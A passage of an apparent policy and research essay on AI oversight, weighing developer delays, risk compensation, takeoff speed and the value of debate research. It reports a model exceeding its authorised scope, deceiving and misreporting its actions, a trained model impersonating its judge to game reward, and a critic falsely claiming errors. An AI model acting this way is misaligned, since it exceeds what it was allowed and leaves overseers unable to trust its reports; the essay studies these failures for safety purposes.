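Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it can use it for safety and security research. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. By his estimates, a short wait for each new model has several times the effect of the longer one-off delay to pretraining. These estimates are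 medians of wide distributions from one group's model, so the comparison is more useful than the exact figures.

Every 2026 development delay with a published length is shorter than the three to six months Christiano expected for subtle risks. Developers may delay again, and his estimate was not for a particular model or year. But Alfour, the more pessimistic of the two, accepted the same figures, so both may have expected too much delay.

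Tech Trenches also questions whether outsiders can know that Anthropic delayed anything, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its stock-market filing of 26 October. The author takes this as a sign that the delay is real, since a false statement there would carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause.

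Embedded evaluators could help settle such doubts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and the company has since begun working with some. Verification also matters for the race, because a rival that can't confirm a delay has little reason to match it.

### Making every developer pay

An oversight method that slows all developers equally doesn't reduce anyone's lead. If the rival in the invented example also has to use the 25 per cent method, both programmes take 30 months and the company stays three months ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic both made proposals along these lines on 30 November.

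In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. The company also says, according to the article, that it now often makes safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow comparable rules.

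OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company under competitive pressure could therefore improve its models in ways that perplexity doesn't capture.

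Amodei instead wants a law under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release. He also proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Lifland estimates that if this waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

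Such rules would also reduce the delay that oversight adds for a developer. If the law already requires a 90-day wait, a three-month study of the new model doesn't further delay the research that would build on it. OpenAI's proposal could have an even stronger effect, because the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. Better oversight would then let a developer proceed sooner, so competition would increase demand for better oversight. Developers would also have an incentive to find the method that passed with the least effort, so the benefit depends on how well the test distinguishes methods that work from methods that only appear to work.

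In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. So Meta has accepted some delay, but it wants to decide for itself when. If each company decides separately, the problem of the 25 per cent method remains unsolved, because a company that used it would still lose some of its lead.

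### Government and the limits of an American lead

The US government has so far declined to impose a slower pace. Two days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes Trump's position to rivalry with China and a preference for minimal regulation, and describes Congress as divided. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in superintelligence.

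Other governments were no more receptive. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. But Amodei had asked for slower progress so that safety work could keep up, not for a halt, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

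He argues that earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it for alignment. But he also estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States therefore probably can't delay that long without using up its lead, unless China also slows down or the lead grows.

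Amodei proposes restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking cooperation on safety. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as competition allowed.

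For now, the main arrangement between the American government and the companies is the voluntary White House accord of September, which Trump called morally binding. The signatories promised internal controls, external auditors and an independent board committee. On 3 December, officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. These commitments require staff time and auditors' fees, which large companies can easily afford. None of them requires a developer to delay a model, so a company that wants to use slow or expensive oversight still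 risks losing its lead.

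## Whether oversight research leads developers to take more risk

Oversight research could raise the risk of catastrophe if better oversight makes developers confident enough to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. The four-factor formula for the value of the research leaves out how developers react. None of its factors can fall below zero, so it can rate the research as worthless but not as harmful.

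If oversight research led developers to take more risk, that would be risk compensation, where people act less carefully because they feel safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, suggests something similar may have happened in AI. Training on human approval makes models more reliable, and this may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

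A weak safety measure can reduce the will to adopt a stronger one, even if nobody behaves more recklessly. This opportunity cost is distinct from risk compensation, in which, for example, a company adopts debate and then releases a model it would otherwise have withheld. An opportunity cost would arise if a government saw companies using debate and dropped a plan to require something stricter. The size of the risk compensation effect depends on how developers respond to the risk they perceive. The opportunity cost matters only if the stricter plan had a real chance of being adopted.

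### When safer systems cause more accidents

Trammell uses a simple model to show that risk compensation can more than cancel a safety improvement. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and a developer then chooses the capability C of the system it deploys. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S). The developer values survival at C + k and a catastrophe at zero, so k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is below k. The table uses k = 1.

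| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, without a limit | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 86% |

At first the system is too dangerous to deploy, so it harms nobody. Safety work then makes deployment worthwhile, and the chance of survival falls. Further safety work raises that chance again only when the developer has no more capability to add. Aircraft followed roughly this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. However, later safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight.

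The developer in this model understands the risk perfectly and accepts it for the benefits. The effect is much stronger if the developer overrates safety work. Suppose it thinks that doubling S allows four times the capability at the same risk, when doubling S really allows only twice as much. With S at 2, this mistake leads the developer to choose a capability of 3 instead of 1, which lowers the chance of survival from 61 per cent to 22 per cent.

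Trammell does not offer the model as a realistic picture of AI and expects compensation to be only partial in most cases. Evidence from other fields is mixed. The evidence for compensation is especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win a race, but many other studies have found little or none. People may also take years to change their habits, which makes the effect hard to measure.

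The model gives strong risk compensation only if developers are holding back substantially for safety. A commenter on Trammell's post called this "meaningful restraint" and doubted that it existed. Trammell agreed there was little in 2024 but thought it might well develop as systems became more dangerous. AI companies have since delayed some training and releases, so they now have more restraint to give up.

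### Collman's argument and Shah's replies

Joe Collman, an AI safety researcher, raised this worry about debate in 2024, writing to Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind about a post Shah had co-authored, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (zac_kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Collman expected debate research to help with misuse and moderate disasters, but guessed that it does more harm than good overall because it increases the risk of losing control of AI. He wanted people to give risk compensation much more weight when choosing which safety work to do, not to stop doing safety work.

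He expects debate research to uncover the less fundamental problems, which are easier to fix, and to produce systems that look safe but won't stay safe as they become more capable. Shah replied that this argument would count against all alignment work, because some failures will remain whatever researchers do. Unless disaster is certain, removing some failures still makes it less likely.

Collman then argues that perceived risk will fall much further than actual risk. People are used to builders understanding what they build, but AI developers can build systems they don't understand. People also tend to assume that the list of known problems is complete. Developers may overestimate some dangers too, but he doesn't think these errors cancel out, because "being over-cautious around fire doesn't stop us from drowning". Poor measurement could make the problem worse. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns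 that scores on some safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable, so higher scores don't necessarily mean that overall risk has fallen.

Shah answered that safety work in many fields had reduced risk without considering risk compensation. He guessed, for example, that car designers had not spent much time on it when they introduced seat belts. If the argument were sound, he said, most of that work would have done net harm, which he thought was clearly wrong. Collman accepted the record of other fields but said that AI was too different for that record to apply. Shah didn't see why the differences Collman listed should make risk compensation large.

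Collman worries that intelligent, well-informed and slightly overconfident people would take the extra risk, because they might believe that debate will work when it won't. He does not mean reckless companies, since they would press on regardless. He would worry less if everyone who used the research were at least as cautious as Shah. But a single overconfident developer may be enough to cause a disaster. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of trusting debate too much, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent.

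Shah thinks the link between perceived risk and developers' behaviour is very weak. If it were strong, higher perceived risk should also make developers more careful, but he thinks the world would push ahead with capabilities at almost the same speed if all work on building safe AI stopped immediately. Collman agrees about the fastest-moving companies, but he expects disaster unless countries coordinate to an impressive degree. He therefore cares most about how research affects careful decision-makers in worlds where they have real influence.

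Finally, a single AI failure may be unrecoverable. After a car crash, engineers can change the design and drivers can reassess the danger, but after a loss of control over AI there may be nobody able to do either. Collman also thinks that past experience is a weaker guide for AI than for cars, because AI gains new kinds of ability. Shah accepted that comparisons with other fields are often poor, but said that reasoning from first principles is often worse.

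Whether oversight research reduces risk can depend on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the failures developers know about carry a 12 per cent risk of disaster, and that failures nobody has recognised carry another 8 per cent. Debate research cuts the known risk to 2 per cent. The developer now perceives a 2 per cent risk, but the actual risk is 10 per cent, down from 20. If the developer would have deployed the system anyway, the research has halved the risk. If it would have waited, and now deploys because 2 per cent seems acceptable, the research has added a 10 per cent risk.

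Let q be the chance that the developer would have deployed without the research, and assume that it certainly deploys with it. The research then lowers the risk if

20q > 10

so q has to be above one half. Shah's view implies that q is close to 1 for the industry as a whole. Collman is thinking of worlds where it is much lower. The example favours Collman by treating waiting as safe, when a developer that waits may simply deploy later. Waiting also leaves existing models in use. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, a lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months at each level.

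### Whether stronger measures were ever likely

Collman's list of risky behaviour includes failing to push for stronger safety measures or international coordination. Shah objected that these are opportunity costs. He said that how much they matter depends on how much developers will pay for safety, how much time is left, and how feasible the stronger measures are. He thought he was more optimistic about money and time than most safety researchers at AI companies, but he was pessimistic about feasibility. Collman replied that how much safety the stronger measures would add also matters.

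Shah put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research, including academic work, below 5 per cent. He said it should probably be below 1 per cent, but he was reluctant to give such small probabilities for any claim about society. Collman's preferred technical alternative was guaranteed safe AI, in which developers show that a system meets a formal safety specification. He supported it only for the most demanding specifications, which might give real guarantees. Shah put the chance that anyone would build transformative AI this way in the near future far below 1 per cent. The strictest level seemed impossible to him even in theory, because it would require a general method for telling whether any program will eventually stop.

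Collman did not find these numbers foolish. He mostly expects work on such specifications to show how hard the problem is and to give regulators something definite to point to. He fears that debate research has the opposite effect on governments. If officials see safety teams at several companies pursuing one approach, they may conclude that experts think it is good enough, when the researchers are pursuing it only because they doubt that anyone would adopt a better one.

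Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has made a similar point about alignment research in general. *a brief list of ways ai safety efforts could be net negative* quotes him as saying that policy will depend partly on how tractable alignment looks. That makes it plausible that alignment research affects policy, but it doesn't show that debate research has displaced any stronger measure. Shah thought existing work on weaker measures was not a big reason that stronger ones had poor prospects. If he is right, stopping debate research would do little to improve those prospects.

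Shah conceded that if only coordination can do much to prevent disaster, then much technical work, including debate, looks harmful because it weakens the will to coordinate. He doesn't believe that premise. Collman gave perhaps a 25 per cent chance that there is a low-risk way to solve alignment with AI assistants without a huge slowdown. The chance that people would find it and follow it in practice seemed to him to be below 10 per cent.

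### Gradual, sudden and hurried transitions

In a gradual transition, developers who are too confident may discover their mistake in time. A model that exploits a flawed reward will probably do something bad but survivable before a stronger one does something catastrophic. Suppose each generation has a 30 per cent chance of failing in a way that exposes a hidden fault while the damage is still repairable. Over six generations, the chance of at least one warning is 88 per cent. If a single jump covers the same distance, the chance is only 30 per cent. An ability that appears suddenly could leave developers with no warning.

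Oversight research can also change the number of warnings developers get. If training through debate removes the visible symptoms of a fault but leaves the fault, the chance of a warning might fall from 30 to 10 per cent per generation, and the chance of at least one warning over six generations from 88 to 47 per cent. This is why Collman thinks that an approach that hides symptoms is probably harmful. Research into how debate fails would make warnings more likely. Collman said he would be pretty keen on most practical technical approaches, including debate, if he expected people to have 25 years to get things right.

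In an unrestrained race, how risky AI seems may hardly affect what developers do. If so, making it seem safer won't make them much bolder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. The limited experimental evidence also suggests that competition can matter more than the level of risk.

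In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 60 per cent as when it was 90. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and they tended to choose it more often when they were behind. These last two results came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses failed. Participants risked only their own payoff, whereas a company developing AI may put everyone at risk.

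If competing developers respond this little to risk, q is close to 1 and Collman's objection is much weaker. But oversight research may also accomplish less. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that risk evaluation loses much of its value if nobody can stop development when the results are bad. Oversight that improves the model by rewarding better behaviour during training can still help a developer that does not intend to stop.

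Regulation could also create risk compensation. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe to, for example, 1 per cent a month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that under such a limit, more productive safety research mainly shortens the delay. In Gan's scenario, a lab needs at least 17.2 months of safety research to bring its final model under a similar limit, even if it devotes all its computing power to it. Doubling that research's productivity would cut this to 8.6 months, but the permitted monthly risk would stay the same.

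Finishing sooner still helps because people are exposed to the risk for less time. A risk of 1 per cent a month adds up to about 26 per cent over 30 months and 18 per cent over 20. But if assessors overrate a new oversight method and the true risk is 3 per cent a month, the total over 20 months is about 45 per cent. A rule that fixes how a lab divides its computing power avoids this problem. It also fixes when new capabilities arrive, so better safety research lowers the risk instead of making them arrive sooner.

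### Evidence from release decisions

There is very little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether safety methods lead developers to take more risk, and none of it concerns debate. No known release of a frontier model has depended on a scalable oversight protocol.

In the clearest recent case, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, safety testing led the company to take less risk. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model exceeded its authorised scope, was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it was also better at complex tasks. The tests raised the perceived risk. Tests that find faults should generally make developers more careful in this way, whereas a method that appears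 to fix faults could make them less careful.

OpenAI has also loosened restrictions after improving its safeguards, such as when it restored limited access to a long-running model after adding new tests and monitoring. This could be risk compensation or a sensible response to a system that had become safer. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the company's estimate of the risk fell further than the risk itself. Companies could make this easier to check by recording before each release how much risk they think a safety method has removed, then comparing that estimate with the failures found later.

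## When debate research would change a decision

Oversight research adds little if AI companies would have built the same methods anyway, which is more likely in a slow takeoff. Two arguments based on this point, from 2022 and 2014, count against the thesis that oversight research matters most in a slow takeoff.

### What companies would build anyway

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that an alignment researcher's job depends on takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, alignment problems show up in systems too weak to be catastrophic, and the industry works on them for its own reasons. Researchers who worry about catastrophe then have to predict what the industry will neglect. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so the people already worried about it should assume that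 they will have to do most of the research.

Shlegeris argues that a company training a model to answer hard questions will use its existing models to help check the answers, and that having models debate each other is an easy next step. He would be surprised if companies never used such methods, but he isn't sure they will push them to their limits. He therefore sees Irving and Christiano's work mainly as a systematic attempt to find out how far the obvious methods can go.

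Companies have since done some of what he predicted. Li and colleagues note that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has relied on something close to debate, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Companies had a commercial reason to build this simple version of debate for mathematics, but there is much less sign of it in other fields.

Recent experiments suggest that a company testing debate only on its current models might drop a part of the method that it will need later. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that removing the rebuttals from a debate made no measurable difference to the judge, so a single critique gives most of the benefit with less compute. Kenton and colleagues also saw no advantage in a rebuttal with their standard judge. A company that ran both tests on its current models would sensibly drop the rebuttal.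 But the rebuttal did help once Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, which is roughly what happens as the capability gap grows.

Other failures can be detected only with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues tried two simpler remedies before choosing a critic. When the judge saw two solutions side by side, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. When the model had to write its solution in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. A company that tried the same remedies on policy reports would have no answer key, so it would see the reward rise without seeing these failures.

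So Shlegeris's argument counts against research that repeats what companies are about to do, and much less against research on weak judges and tasks people can't check. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* adds that the alignment research people do today is worth less if AI systems that pose little risk of takeover can do research. The post also says it is plausible that aligning models on tasks people can evaluate isn't very hard and that companies will do it anyway to make their models useful, a view it describes as apparently fairly common among alignment researchers. Even if that view is right, it doesn't cover the tasks people can't evaluate, which are the ones debate is for.

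### Why extra work may count for more in a fast takeoff

In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) reach the stronger conclusion that safety researchers should generally concentrate on fast takeoffs. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would much prefer a slow takeoff, in which researchers would know what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also spread, perhaps until there was hundreds of times as much safety work as before. But with so much work coming anyway, a little more now makes hardly any difference. A fast takeoff would have far less safety work in total, so each extra piece counts for more.

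The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose, for example, that alignment takes some unknown number of researcher-years, and that people put in 1,000 in a fast takeoff and 100,000 in a slow one. Another 10 matter only if they bring the total up to the number required. If that number is equally likely to lie in any tenfold range between 100 and 10 million, the extra 10 have about a 0.09 per cent chance of making the difference in the fast takeoff and a 0.0009 per cent chance in the slow one. A researcher should then prepare for the fast takeoff unless it is more than a hundred times less likely than the slow one.

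A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post asked whether this depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment in the example were certain to take between 50,000 and 200,000 researcher-years, a fast takeoff would end badly with or without the extra 10, and they could help only in a slow one. The reply was that difficulty should change the conclusion only modestly. None of the arguments about how hard the problem is seemed very robust, so people should treat a broad range of difficulties as possible. Justifying such a narrow range would require understanding the problem very well and having good grounds to trust that understanding. The reply remains a good one because people still disagree widely about the difficulty.

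*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) generalises the point. Other things being equal, it favours working earlier and focusing on risks that might arrive early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably join in later.

All this concerns safety work in general, and the case for oversight research is weaker. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that the most viable ways of preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones, and says these are likely to work less well if capabilities rise rapidly. Work on debate may therefore be scarce in a fast takeoff, yet an extra month of it may still achieve little.

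In their 2014 argument, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also considered only human labour. A fast takeoff might now include a great deal of AI labour, such as the eight years of alignment work that the optimists calculate could be done in two months. That would make extra human work less scarce than Cotton-Barratt and Ord assumed. However, the AI labour would arrive only once near-human systems exist, and people would need a way to judge it from the first day, so work that helps them do that would still be scarce.

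### Four scenarios with invented numbers

The two arguments mostly concern one of the four factors in the value of oversight research, the share that would not have happened otherwise. The table uses invented numbers throughout to show the product of all four factors for gradual and fast transitions, with either cautious or racing developers.

| Scenario | Ready in time | Works, if ready | Used, if it works | Not done anyway | Value |
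|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, cautious | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.038 |
| Gradual, racing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.036 |
| Fast, cautious | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.039 |
| Fast, racing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

In the gradual, cautious scenario, debate research is likely to be ready and developers are likely to use it, but they would have done four fifths of it themselves anyway. Racing developers would do less of the research themselves, but they are also less willing to use it. In the fast, cautious scenario, the research is half as likely to be ready, but most of it would not exist without the people doing it now.

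The simple thesis holds if the last column is left out. The first three factors alone give 0.192 for the gradual, cautious scenario, 0.072 for the gradual, racing one, 0.056 for the fast, cautious one and 0.006 for the fast, racing one. The gradual, cautious scenario loses its advantage when the last column is included only because companies would do so much of the work anyway.

The top three scenarios are too close for their order to be meaningful. Raising the share not done anyway from 0.20 to 0.21 puts the gradual, cautious scenario first. Larger changes, still well within the reasonable range, completely reorder the top three.

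| One change | New value | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, cautious: not done anyway, 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.077 | First |
| Gradual, cautious: not done anyway, 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.019 | Third |
| Gradual, racing: used, 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.060 | First |
| Fast, cautious: ready in time, 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.020 | Third |
| Fast, racing: used, 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.011 | Last |
| Fast, racing: works, 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.016 | Last |

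The fast, racing scenario's last place is much more secure. Even if developers were certain to use the method, its value in this scenario would reach only 0.027. Raising the chance that the method works from 0.1 to about two thirds is the only single change that could bring the scenario level with the others, and no experiment so far supports so high a chance for a system improving that quickly.

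The product leaves out how much a working method would lower the risk. Forethought expects the risk of an AI takeover to be higher when takeoff is faster. If working oversight lowered the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points in the gradual, cautious scenario and by 40 in the fast, racing one, the research would reduce expected risk by 0.19 percentage points in the first and 0.22 in the second. Oversight would have to lower the risk by about seven times as much in the fast scenario to reverse the order, so a moderately higher risk there would not be enough. Risk compensation would make a reversal less likely.

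The likelihood of each scenario also matters. If each racing scenario has a 40 per cent chance and each cautious one 10 per cent, the gradual, racing scenario accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the expected value, although it ranks third in the table. A funder who accepted those probabilities would care most about whether hurried developers use the methods they already have.

### A funder's allocation

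A funder has to divide money among four kinds of debate research: theory, experiments on judges, work that cuts the cost of oversight, and tests of where debate fails. Each raises different factors. Readiness in a gradual transition is already 0.8 in the table, so improving it further could increase the value by at most a quarter. The chance that racing developers use a method is only 0.3. Doubling that chance would double the value of the gradual, racing scenario, which is a reason to fund cheaper methods.

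One theoretical result, Li and colleagues' proof about protocols that treat human judgement as a black box, should already change funding decisions. It makes another protocol of that kind a poor investment. A funder of theory would do better to pay for work on the structure of human judgement, such as which mistakes people make and how those mistakes are related.

The next study worth funding would measure how stable real arguments are. Researchers could take a few hundred important questions, have experts write out their best arguments, and estimate ρ, the sensitivity to small errors, for each. With five rounds and ρ at 4, as in the earlier example, catching a lie with 95 per cent probability would take about 3,000 debates. With ρ at 20, it would take nearly 10 million. If most important questions had a ρ that high, a funder should move money from this family of protocols to something else.

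Experiments with different judges can help show which oversight method suits which judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the consensus they reach. It beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average with the weakest judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent with two stronger tiers of judge. The comparison used a single pair of models, so it needs repeating. If the result held up, funders would have a reason to support collaborative formats for cases where a large capability gap leaves the judge much weaker than the models. However, these formats give up debate's main safeguard, because neither model gains by exposing the other, and two copies of a scheming model could agree on a falsehood. The experiment worth funding would therefore include models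 that try to mislead the judge.

Theory can address cost too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can settle a question, the judge needs at most

log₂ s + 3

bits. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent names a gate whose output is wrong. For a circuit of a billion gates, naming one takes about 30 bits. The judge then reads the claimed output of that gate and its two inputs, which makes 33 bits in all.

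The saving is enormous, but the proof again gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so it doesn't deal with obfuscated arguments. Judging a research plan also takes longer than reading a single bit. A developer in a race would find an experiment more persuasive if it showed that a judge model trained on 1,000 human verdicts did as well as one trained on 10,000.

Some of this research is also much more likely than the rest to happen without the funder's support. The study by Kenton and colleagues had eleven authors, all at Google DeepMind or recently there, and used a proprietary dataset and training algorithm. An outside group could hardly match it, and the company evidently pays for such work already. A funder could find out more by asking companies what they plan to do over the next two years. If several planned large training experiments with debate, the funder should leave those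 to them and pay for theory or independent failure tests.

The funder needs these answers earlier than anyone else. If awarding a grant takes six months, the research eighteen and adoption by a company another six, the funder needs them thirty months before the arrival of the systems the research is meant for. Failure tests on existing models might take a third of that time. A grant proposal from the Global Priorities Project therefore recommends direct safety work if human-level AI will come soon, and theory and capacity building if it is further off.

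Forethought also divides the labour by resource. It compares a world in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 with one in which it happens by 2035, and estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the second if people avoid a takeover. Preparing for 2027 therefore makes sense only for someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend a great deal of money well in a year or two. Forethought calls the estimates rough and says that making them on another day could have reversed the order. The division of labour is more plausible than the numbers, and under it a researcher and a funder who agree about everything else can reasonably prepare for different takeoffs.

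### A developer's choice to train the next model

A developer that plans to use its current model to judge the next one has to decide whether the judging will remain reliable during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes an audit that requires no training and checks the two conditions described earlier: the critic must be more accurate than the judge, and the judge must test what the critic says. In the three pairs of models that passed, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. If the planned pair fails the audit, the developer should change the judge or its instructions before starting the run.

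A pair can pass the audit and still fail under training, so the developer also needs a trial run. In the failure Kenton and colleagues describe, a model trained without a critic began writing comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90 per cent of its answers by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer could watch for both signs on work that has no answer key. The second sign is ambiguous, though, because a weakened judge's assessments also grew shorter in trials where a critic and a rebuttal were keeping accuracy up.

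In another trial, Kenton and colleagues tested debate against bad intentions by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. This is only mildly encouraging, because the model had no aim of its own for training to overcome. When they gave a similar instruction to a critic facing the weakened judge, the critic kept claiming nonexistent arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting the claims. A trial in which researchers first trained the model to misbehave should matter more to a developer, but Kenton and colleagues leave that to future work.

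An informative test may still not change a decision. Suppose that a developer will go ahead if it thinks the chance of an exploited judge is below 10 per cent, and that its current estimate is 5 per cent. One test flags 80 per cent of set-ups with an exploited judge and 10 per cent of those without one. A flag raises the estimate to about 30 per cent, so the developer stops. A weaker test flags 50 per cent of set-ups with an exploited judge and 30 per cent of those without one. A flag raises the estimate to only about 8 per cent, so the developer goes ahead whatever the result, and the test has no value for this decision.

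Failure tests are therefore useful to a developer only above a certain accuracy, and the more confident the developer already is, the more accurate the tests must be. Judge experiments help the tests reach that accuracy by showing which set-ups tend to go wrong.

A developer needs the trial's result early enough to act on it before the training run starts. If a trial takes six weeks and fixing and repeating it takes another six, a developer with four months between generations has a month to spare, while one with two months has to rely on a trial from an earlier model. The developer also needs to know in advance how much debate will slow training. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so reaching peak accuracy took more steps. A developer who discovers this slowdown halfway through a race with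 competitors may well drop the critic. Research that removed the delay would be more likely to change that decision than research that raised accuracy further.

### A regulator's acceptance of a safety case

A regulator like the one Amodei proposes, with the power to block a model, would have to decide whether a safety case built on debate is good enough. Theoretical work on debate and tests of where debate fails are the research most relevant to that decision.

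A regulator can learn from the theory what kind of claim a developer can make. When a single decision could be disastrous, the per-question guarantee of Li and colleagues' protocol is closer to what a regulator needs than the average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues also expect their protocol to be easier to train. If an experiment confirmed that trained debaters settle on honest play, a regulator could reasonably accept a case for using the model on work whose arguments are known to be stable. Without that experiment, the theorem applies to ideal debaters and provides little evidence about the model in the application.

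A measured error rate would be more direct evidence, and a regulator should ask for a test large enough to establish it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system is wrong in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases, a developer needs the system to answer about 3,000 test questions with known answers without an error. If the system makes one error, the developer needs about 4,700 questions. The fast system in the earlier example of contained research needed an error rate of 0.002 per cent, and showing that would take about 150,000 questions without an error. If an expert spends half an hour checking each one, that is 75,000 hours, or about forty people working for a year. The questions also have to resemble the system's real work, and the system must not behave better because it recognises a test.

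Until a larger experiment shows that reading a debate on one question helps people answer others, a regulator should assume that each important claim needs its own debate. A developer might otherwise save effort by debating a sample of questions and relying on its staff's improved understanding for the rest. Carro and colleagues tested something similar by having people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, and Carro and colleagues describe the benefit as transferring, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise provides no real evidence of an effect.

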